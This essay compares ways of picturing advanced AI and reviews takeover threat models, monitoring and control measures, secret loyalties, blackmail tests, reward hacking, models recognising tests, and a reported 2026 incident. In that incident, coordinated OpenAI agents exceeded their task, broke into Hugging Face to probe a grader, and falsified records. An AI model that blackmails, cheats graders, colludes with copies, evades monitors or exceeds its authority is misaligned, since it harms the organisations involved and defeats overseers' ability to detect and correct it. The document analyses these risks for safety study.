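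Developers steer current models largely by training them on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Aschenbrenner expects descendants of this method to "mostly work fine" on systems at about the human level, because people can still judge what those systems do. The method fails once the rater can't tell good work from bad. His example is an AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. The rater wouldn't know whether the code contains a hidden way in for attackers.

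In Aschenbrenner's account, the first remote workers are mostly manageable. The danger comes from their successors, perhaps less than a year later, after automated researchers have rebuilt AI several times. The early systems may also reason in English that people can read. He thinks the later ones almost certainly won't, because there must be more efficient ways for a machine to think.

He qualifies the reassuring half of this account himself. AI is uneven, so by the time a system matches a human researcher at whatever the researcher does worst, it will be far ahead at other things. There may never be a period when the remote worker is simply a person's equal. He compares supervising such a system to a smart high-school pupil overseeing someone with a doctorate, and supervising true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same.

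His account of training raises a harder problem for the image. He imagines a model that learns to run a business and make money by trial and error over long periods. Because the training reinforces whatever succeeds, it can reinforce lying, fraud and hacking when they make money. Developers would need to add constraints such as "don't break the law" to prevent this, and he says nobody knows how to do that reliably for systems whose actions people can't follow. He therefore advises labs to avoid training on the outcomes of long tasks for as long as possible.

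But that kind of training is the natural way to produce a worker that can finish projects lasting weeks. Labs already reward reasoning models for correct results, and the obvious way to extend this to longer projects is to reward success on those too. So the ability that makes the worker valuable probably comes from the training Aschenbrenner considers most risky. The way engineers would produce the worker links it to misalignment more closely than anything in the job description does. This still isn't a prediction of misalignment, because developers might check the steps as well as the outcome, and Aschenbrenner allows that things could turn out "benign by default".

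His plan is to make slightly superhuman systems trustworthy and then have millions of them work out how to align the next generation. It helps somewhat that judging work is easier than producing it. A paper that takes months or years to write takes a couple of hours to assess. AI critics can help further, for instance by pointing out one suspicious line in a million to a reviewer. For problems beyond any reviewer, he hopes that a model taught to be honest about easy questions will stay honest about hard ones. He and his OpenAI colleagues tested a version of this by having a small model supervise a larger one, and found that it closed only part of the gap between them.

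The plan is circular, as Aschenbrenner points out, because the labs would rely on safety research by systems whose honesty is in question. The labs could check some of that research, such as an experiment with a measurable result. But he also says that good measures of alignment barely exist, and that progress on safety could fall behind progress on ability because ability is easier to measure.

He wants a second layer of protection in case alignment fails. The systems would run in data centres cut off from outside networks, developers would remove knowledge of biology and chemistry from their training, and other AIs would monitor them. He suggests that monitoring might need as much computing power as the work itself. On fixed hardware, that would cut his 100 million researchers to 50 million, with the other half of the computing power used for monitoring. He concedes that a true superintelligence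 could probably get around almost any security scheme. He also says the labs were not on track to build even these defences, and concludes that "we're counting way too much on luck here."

### "If it chose to"

Amodei's 2024 essay set aside unaligned AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if for some reason it chose to. He doesn't think its lack of bodies would prevent this, since it could operate existing robots, design new ones or pay people to act for it. He therefore thinks the key question is how likely AI models are to behave this way.

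A forum post, *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, responds by imagining humans living in a data centre run by less intelligent beings who might delete them. It asks whether those humans would try to take control of the world outside. Most readers will think they would, because people fear death and resent captivity. Humans evolved those motives, and the thought experiment assumes that AIs share them. A model may have picked up something similar from training on human writing, but that claim needs separate evidence.

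Amodei rejects the confident claim that a takeover can't happen because developers train models to do as they are told, so a model has no more source of murderous impulses than a Roomba does. He replies that training is more like growing something than building it, and that models have already deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests.

Amodei disputes the argument that an AI takeover is inevitable. According to that argument, power is useful for almost any goal, so a model trained to reach many different goals would learn to seek power in general, and would eventually seek it at humanity's expense. He objects that this treats an AI as if it pursued one narrow goal single-mindedly. In Anthropic's research, models seem to inherit a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training selects among these characters. Later training can also teach a model how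 to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the goal. Similarly, a human programmer could, in theory, fix bugs more reliably if she ran the company, but she responds to a bug report by fixing the bug, not by trying to take over the company.

His own, more modest argument is that unpredictable training produces many odd behaviours, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. His argument doesn't require any particular one of these to be likely, because he thinks poor control combined with intelligence, independence and persistence is enough to make the danger real.

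This argument avoids much disputable theory about what AIs must want, and it establishes that a takeover is possible. It gives little indication of how large the risk is, because "some fraction" could be one in ten or one in a billion. Amodei says misalignment is neither inevitable nor "even probable, from first principles", and that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

His examples also do not show that a dangerous AI could take over. If one copy in a million went wrong independently, a country of 50 million would contain 50 rogue geniuses. They could do terrible things, much as terrorists could, but nearly all of the other geniuses could oppose them. A takeover requires a large share of the copies to go wrong in compatible ways at about the same time. That is less far-fetched for the copies than for 50 million people, because the copies share their training.

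To reduce the risk, Amodei wants to train models on a written set of values, examine their internal workings and monitor them in use. He also wants laws that make companies disclose what they find. Anthropic calls its written values a constitution, and its aim for 2026 was a Claude that "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". These measures all concern how a model is disposed to act or whether people would detect a problem, and he would have little reason to propose them if the definition of powerful AI had settled either question.

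### Beyond genius

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think both images understate the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they agree with Amodei that developers grow AI and can't predict what it will want, but they draw a much darker conclusion. They argue that training produces preferences only loosely related to what it rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants also enjoy sweeteners with no calories. They think a superintelligence could almost certainly get more of whatever strange things it wanted by using the land, energy and matter that humans depend on, even if it hated no one.

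Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that human comparisons convey what superintelligence would be like. An official can imagine blockading a country of geniuses or bargaining with it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare a conflict with superintelligence to a chess game against a far stronger program, in which a player can be sure of losing but unable to predict a single move.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect AI at the level they describe to help build something more capable, so a reader who plans for 50 million geniuses at ten times human speed may be planning for a stage that lasts only a year.

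The length of that stage therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can't learn to control superintelligence by trial and error, because the first serious failure would also be the last. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the period when AI is only somewhat smarter than people and mistakes are still survivable. Developers can learn a lot from misbehaving workers if that period lasts years, but very little if it lasts weeks, which would undermine his plan.

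The other disagreement is about what follows from unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that nearly all the preferences training might produce would be fatal in a superintelligence. Amodei has to show that a humanlike character would survive as labs train models harder on results and the models become far more capable than people. Current models seem closer to his description than to a system that single-mindedly pursues a goal. But the predicted danger comes from much more capable systems, so the behaviour of current models is only weak evidence for either view.

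### Whether ordinary controls are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that an AI's capability does not by itself give it power to affect the world, because people decide how much power to hand over. Other industries already limit dangerous or unreliable systems by auditing and monitoring them, giving them only the access their tasks require, and installing fail-safes that shut them off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also doubt that an organisation would put a system in charge of something important before it had worked reliably on less important tasks, by which time any gross misalignment should have become apparent.

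This is more persuasive against a long conspiracy than against a short one. Suppose that monitors catch only 1 per cent of harmful steps and that each step is an independent chance to catch one. Over n steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each step of a plan independently has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one step is about 99 per cent for a plan with 500 steps and about 10 per cent for a plan with ten. A takeover through secretly acquired money, servers and human helpers would probably involve many steps, so even poor monitoring could expose it. A single cyberattack might involve very few steps, which would make detection less likely.

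The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which could easily be wrong. If the monitor is an AI with the same blind spots as the worker, it may miss all 500 steps for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test can also build the good record that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Detection helps only if people act in time, and at 100 times human speed, a model does the equivalent of nearly two years of human thinking during a one-week investigation.

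Employers also have a reason to weaken the controls. Having somebody approve every action removes much of the saving that made the remote worker attractive, and competitors may be less careful. AI agents have already broken into real organisations during tests run by AI companies, so even specialists don't always contain them. These failures count against relying on ordinary controls as companies now practise them, but they don't show that better controls would fail. Some restrictions, such as making an agent unable to release payments, hold however clever the agent is.

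### Coups by obedient workers

If alignment succeeds completely and every copy of the AI does exactly what its owner wants, humans as a group would keep control, but most people could still lose it to a small group. Replacing human labour contributes much more directly to this outcome than to a revolt by AI, because it removes people who might refuse an order, as in Amodei's warning about autocrats, but doesn't give the software that replaces them any reason to rebel.

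Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this point to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways that AI could help a small group that would otherwise need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and staff:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve every customer but would side with that person in a crisis. The model might pass the loyalty on to the systems it helped to build.
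- A few people could have sole use of the most capable AI, and with it better weapons, hacking and strategy than anyone else.

Karnofsky considers secret loyalties a practical problem that researchers can start on now. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists preventing them among 39 projects he would like to see.

The arithmetic that helps a monitor catch a conspiracy also applies to human plotters. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to cooperate and fails if any of them refuses. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the coup succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If obedient software replaces 950 of them, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. The real change would be smaller, because people watch what others do before they decide, and one refusal rarely stops a coup. But each replacement still helps the plotters, so they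 could benefit before AI takes over the whole economy.

This argument also requires someone to have a motive, but people have attempted coups for as long as there have been governments. That gives it a large advantage over the argument about revolt, which requires an explanation of where an AI's hostility would come from.

A remote worker can draft orders, pay troops and read intercepted messages, but it can't hold a parliament building. Anyone arguing that AI could enable a coup therefore still has to show that the plotters would have armed drones, robots or enough loyal soldiers, as well as better AI than the courts, the legislature and the rest of the armed forces. Amodei believes that defences against AI-enabled tyranny will work only with comparably powerful AI, so distributing capable systems widely would make a coup harder.

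Finally, for a coup to work, the AI would have to obey unlawful orders, which developers could try to prevent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Such a system would have to obey its owner in most cases but recognise the orders it should refuse, even in a crisis when two officials both claim to be the lawful president. That is harder to specify and test than plain obedience. It also means developers can't treat every refusal as a sign of misalignment, because a well-designed system would refuse some instructions.

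Amodei proposes checks on the people who give the orders. He worries that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button", and suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also suggests that AI companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let single individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. Such a promise would be easier to verify than a model's loyalties, although a company planning a coup would presumably break it.

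### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without an AI rebelling or anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if laws and voting rights stay the same.

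The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their income from AI labour would have more money to influence the government, which would depend on them for revenue. A firm or country that resisted by keeping people in charge of slow decisions would fall behind one that didn't, and each step might look reasonable to whoever took it.

The payroll clerk, for example, pays income tax, and she and her colleagues can strike. A government that relies on millions like her has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If it relied instead on taxes from a few data-centre owners, she could still vote, but it would lose little revenue by ignoring her between elections. Oil states are a partial precedent. Many political scientists have argued that governments with large oil revenues are less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens. This is disputed,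 and Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, remains a democracy.

Amodei shares much of this concern. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. He can imagine that, with a country of geniuses, AI and related companies would earn about $3 trillion a year and individuals would hold fortunes well into the trillions. He worries that the concentration of influence has already begun.

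Amodei's more hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries grow by 10 per cent a year. It also imagines AI helping citizens to claim benefits, making legal decisions more impartial and finding common ground between political opponents. Amodei doesn't want AI simply to replace judges, and he recognises that countries would have to choose to adopt such systems. Any of these steps could be a real improvement. But a finance ministry that had relied on AI for twenty years might employ nobody able to run the economy without it, and voters would then struggle to use their right to go back to human officials.

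Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has missing premises. One is that AI replaces nearly all valuable human labour, since people who keep some indispensable work also keep some leverage. Economists often point to comparative advantage, which means people can still gain by specialising in whatever they do least badly compared with AI. Amodei doubts that this would protect workers if AI were thousands of times more productive, because even a tiny cost of dealing with humans could outweigh the gains from trade. Wages might also be very low.

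Another premise is that institutions respond to people mainly because they need people's work. Pensioners are a counterexample, since they do little paid work but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. They may be a poor guide to a society that needs almost nobody's labour, however, because they live among workers who pay taxes and expect to draw pensions themselves. No democracy has had an electorate in which almost everyone's labour was unneeded.

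Anyone making this argument also has to explain why people wouldn't use AI to defend their own interests. Citizens with loyal and highly capable assistants could follow legislation, organise and notice when an agency stopped answering to the public. Competition is the main reason to think this might fail, because an assistant can tell people that a change is harmful without giving them any means of stopping it. Much would then depend on who owned the computers that ran the assistants, and whether voters acted while the government still needed their taxes.

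Slow adoption of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would give voters more time to do that. It offers less protection against a coup, because a ruler might need to automate only the security services and a few ministries. The remote worker is the more useful image for both dangers. The country of geniuses leads people to watch for a hostile foreign power, whereas the remote worker draws attention to the important change, which is AI replacing human employees inside existing institutions.

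## Where a worker or a citizen is a poor model of an AI copy

A company that replaces a hundred payroll clerks with a hundred copies of one AI model may still pay its staff every month. But the clerks had separate upbringings, could go to prison for theft and might have reported one another for wrongdoing. Employers and governments rely on such facts about people without thinking about it, and few of these facts are true of copies.

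### Employee, citizen and copy

Some of the differences make AI copies more dangerous than people and others make them safer:

| Trait | Employee | Citizen | AI copy | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of motives | Upbringing, needs and ambitions | The same, plus ties to a country | Training on human writing, then on rewards and written values | Mostly raises it, because developers can't reliably predict the result |
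| Independence from colleagues | Has her own history and judgement | Belongs to one of many groups and parties | Shares its weights with every other copy | Raises the risk of failure on a large scale |
| Legal liability | Courts can fine or jail her | Courts can fine or jail her | None of its own; courts must look to the developer or user | Raises it |
| Reasons to obey | Pay, career and conscience | Law, habit and belief in the government | Training and the instructions it receives | Could go either way |
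| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Quick for anyone with the weights and enough chips | Raises it |
| Inspection | Interviews, references and audits | Surveys and police inquiries | Records, written reasoning and some internal workings | Lowers it |
| Pausing | Suspension, which she can contest | Imprisonment | The operator can switch it off | Lowers it if somebody notices in time |
| Retraining | Slow, and needs her cooperation | Slower still | One change reaches every copy | Lowers it if the training works |

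The threat of prison deters a clerk because she doesn't want to go there. A fine on an AI developer gives the company a reason to test its models more carefully, but it affects a model's behaviour only through the changes the company makes in response.

It is harder to judge whether a model would be more obedient than an employee. A model has no mortgage to pay or salary to resent, so it lacks some ordinary motives for fraud. But its training can give it a reason to disobey. Amodei describes a lab experiment in which researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived Anthropic employees and subverted their instructions. An employee who read the same claims could ask colleagues about them or resign.

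An AI model is easier to inspect than a worker. A developer can run a model through the same situation a thousand times from the same starting point to see how often it would steal money, which no employer can do with a clerk. Researchers can also look inside the model, though the method is far from complete. Amodei writes that they can identify tens of millions of "features" in Claude's network that correspond to ideas people understand, and can change its behaviour by activating some of them. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding the part that will fail next month.

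### One flaw in a hundred copies

Suppose that 1 per cent of the people a company might hire are untrustworthy. If it hires 100 of them separately, it should expect about one bad employee. Now suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it equally untrustworthy, and that the company runs 100 copies. The expected number of bad workers is still one, but the possible outcomes are very different:

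| | 100 separate hires | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number untrustworthy | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 are | Practically zero | 1% |

Copies are therefore safer when one bad worker can do the damage alone, for example by leaking a secret. The company has a 63 per cent chance of hiring at least one such person but only a 1 per cent chance of running a flawed model. Copies are more dangerous when the damage requires many workers to misbehave together, as a takeover would.

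Many ordinary safeguards rely on people failing independently. For example, a company may require two signatures on a payment because two clerks are unlikely to both be dishonest. If each clerk independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is one in 10,000. If the clerks are copies of the same AI and any dishonesty is shared, that chance is one in 100, so the second signature adds no protection.

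Real copies fall between these extremes, because they receive different instructions and their output is usually somewhat random. A flaw they all share may appear only in some conditions, like a car part that fails only in cold weather, so most copies will work normally at any given time. Once the developer finds the flaw, it can correct every copy by retraining the model.

One response is to use many different AIs to check one another, as rival parties and agencies do in a country. Amodei doubts that this would be enough. Companies across the industry train and align their models with similar methods, which may fail in similar ways, and the cost of training may leave the world with only a few base models. He adds that some technologies favour the attacker, so a few misaligned systems could do great harm even if most others opposed them. These are good reasons not to count on a balance of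 power, but a second model from another company is still useful as a check whenever its faults differ from the first one's.

### Firms made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), argues that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what AIs gain from being digital. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, with all her skill and judgement, or copy a whole team that works well together. Patel also imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw.

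A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person has different aims, like a salesman who cares more about his bonus than about the company's profits. Patel thinks this problem would disappear inside a firm made of copies. In a footnote, however, he expects it to get worse between the AI executives, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. He is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

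The footnote matters more for safety than the efficiencies do. If the copies share the chief executive's aims, the owners lose the protection of staff who might refuse to falsify the accounts. A country that replaced its soldiers with such copies would likewise lose people who might refuse to join a coup. Patel also expects the copies to communicate through the model's internal representations instead of words. That would reduce misunderstandings between them, but auditors would have no ordinary messages to read.

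### Blackmail in an invented office

The blackmail test that Clark described to Congress is part of a larger Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The study tested 16 leading models from several developers as agents in a fictional company, where they could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. The company assigned each model a harmless business goal. Researchers varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with that goal and whether the company planned to replace the model.

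A chart of the results in Conffab's post of the same title (2025) shows that a conflict, a threat, or both could lead to harmful behaviour, while there was no problem when the model faced neither. According to beSpacific's repost of the study's highlights, models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4, which said that the model would "often" attempt blackmail in such scenarios.

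Critics call these tests contrived, with some justification. An employee is unlikely to find evidence of an affair in the inbox on the day they learn of their dismissal, and real offices usually offer some way to object. A test in which the only way to succeed is harmful can show that a model is capable of taking it, but not how often it would do so at work. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognise only afterwards. This is a good reason to run such tests, even though it doesn't establish how often the behaviour would occur.

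The comparison between the four situations is still useful because it suggests that the models didn't start with a general tendency to harm the company, since they caused no trouble when they faced no obstacle. People also behave worse under pressure, but a single announcement might put all 100 of a company's copies under the same pressure.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Amodei's best answer to the objection that such experiments are artificial is a 2025 finding about reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model collects the reward for a task without doing the work, for instance by fooling the program that checks the answer. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments from Anthropic's real production training where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave destructively in other ways.

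Amodei's explanation is that Claude concluded it must be a "bad person" and took on the rest of that character. Consistent with this, the wider misbehaviour stopped when researchers told the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. An auditor can ask a clerk to look for loopholes in the expenses system without making her a thief, though secretly exploiting them might make her next dishonest act easier.

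That comparison with a person is limited, because a clerk who cheats on her expenses rarely becomes destructive in unrelated parts of her life. Amodei gives no figures for how strongly the behaviour spread, so the finding is better evidence of how misalignment can begin than of how common it is. Changing the instructions solved the problem, which is encouraging, but anyone writing sensible rules for staff would have started with the instruction that caused it.

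### Models that recognise a test

Employers use a trial period to learn how a new hire behaves, and AI companies test models before release for the same reason. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. That alone doesn't mean it was hiding anything, since an honest clerk can also recognise an audit. But in another experiment, a test model became more misaligned when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

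This makes good results hard to interpret. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction b of ordinary situations, and that in a fraction s of tests it recognises the test and behaves well. The rate of misbehaviour that the developer measures is

m = b × (1 − s)

A measured rate of 1 per cent could mean a true rate of 1 per cent if the model never recognises a test, or 20 per cent if it recognises 95 per cent of them. To find out which, the developer has to make its tests more realistic, look inside the model or monitor it in ordinary use.

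People also behave better when an inspector visits. But a manager can learn about each of a hundred employees separately over the years and is unlikely to be wrong about all of them, whereas a developer that is wrong about one model is wrong about every copy of it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company Wolf co-founded, while they were supposed to be taking a hacking test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

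OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By accident, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route. Some of the agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

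The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected a grader to read their records and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' work. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the motive as stealing solutions, which by this count was the less common aim.

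The impossible tasks are close to the natural trap that Amodei had warned about. The test's designers didn't plant them to provoke bad behaviour, so the objection that the test was contrived is much weaker here than it is for the blackmail study. But this was still a hacking test, with OpenAI's usual filters on hacking requests switched off, so it is poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same.

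### How the copies worked together

The agents at OpenAI organised a project that nobody had assigned to them. One with a large computing budget divided the work among hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents agreed on who owned which job and how to veto a plan, and some later signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

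This cooperation may have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other copies as instructions. The agents also cooperated much less smoothly than the copies in Patel's imagined firm. They ignored requests to wait, duplicated work and impersonated one another by mistake. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. By 13 July they still hadn't found the general method they wanted for fooling the grader.

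### Going beyond what OpenAI allowed

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. These agents had already taken up cheating, so the figure doesn't show what share of all copies would have joined. It also doesn't separate the effect of shared weights from that of seeing others take part, which can also draw people into a riot.

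The agents' limits were uneven. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, although this same agent had found the way into Hugging Face. It would seem very odd for a person to burgle an office but refuse to lie to its receptionist. A manager who judged this agent by its reply about the email would have badly misjudged it.

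No agent in the records told a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. If 700 people took part in a break-in and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would be less than one in a thousand. Some agents wrote that they had no way to raise an alarm, so giving them one may be part of the remedy. But an employer can't assume that a large group of copies will include an informer, as a large group of human conspirators often does.

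OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had, however, discovered earlier that agents had overloaded an internal system and gained unauthorised control of it. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced that system with a fresh one, which erased the messages the agents had left there. It restarted the tests the next day, and within about 20 hours new agents were leaving messages again. A company can stop and reset agents, which is an advantage over managing people, but a reset doesn't change what the next copies have learned in training.

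### One copy investigating another

The investigation itself tested whether AIs can check one another. Wijk and colleagues had too many long records to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The copies doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen access to submit a harmful change under an innocent description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that the change was malicious, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

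Wijk and colleagues found no clear case of the reviewers lying, though they couldn't rule it out. The reviewers also made plain mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data. Even so, favouring the agent under review is the kind of shared fault that would weaken a system of mutual checks, and it appeared without any plot between the two. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, readers on the forum LessWrong asked why the investigators hadn't used models from other companies. That would at least have shown whether the leniency was particular to OpenAI's model.

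### What the agents were after

The incident is strong evidence that agents can knowingly exceed their authority and cooperate on a large scale to do so, but much weaker evidence of lasting hostility towards people. The agents wrote about deceiving the grader and getting past automatic security checks, but very rarely about deceiving humans. At least 7 per cent of the records contained false entries about what an agent had done, and the ones investigators found were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the grader. The agent that organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding nothing useful there, although its record ends soon afterwards.

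However, a project can outlast the agents working on it. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another with the same task and more computing budget left, and that agent expanded the work. After 13 July, a later group rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signatures. No single copy had to hold an aim for long. Dismissing the ringleader of a human scheme might end it, but here any capable copy could continue from the notes left behind.

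OpenAI's technical report lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Aschenbrenner's remote worker depends heavily on persistence to finish a project that takes weeks. A clerk who keeps looking for a missing invoice until she finds it is a good employee, as long as she wouldn't break into the supplier's office to get it. The agents were persistent but did not reliably stop where they should have, which can cause serious harm even if their only goal is a passing score.

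The investigation couldn't determine whether the agents had deeper aims. OpenAI limited it to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published report. The agreed questions didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The investigators took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

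Other incidents suggest that the problem extends beyond one company or model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. One of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR wants companies to record such incidents and have outsiders examine what drove the worst ones and how training contributed. That will be difficult for this attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of it, and even OpenAI's own researchers can't access the model.
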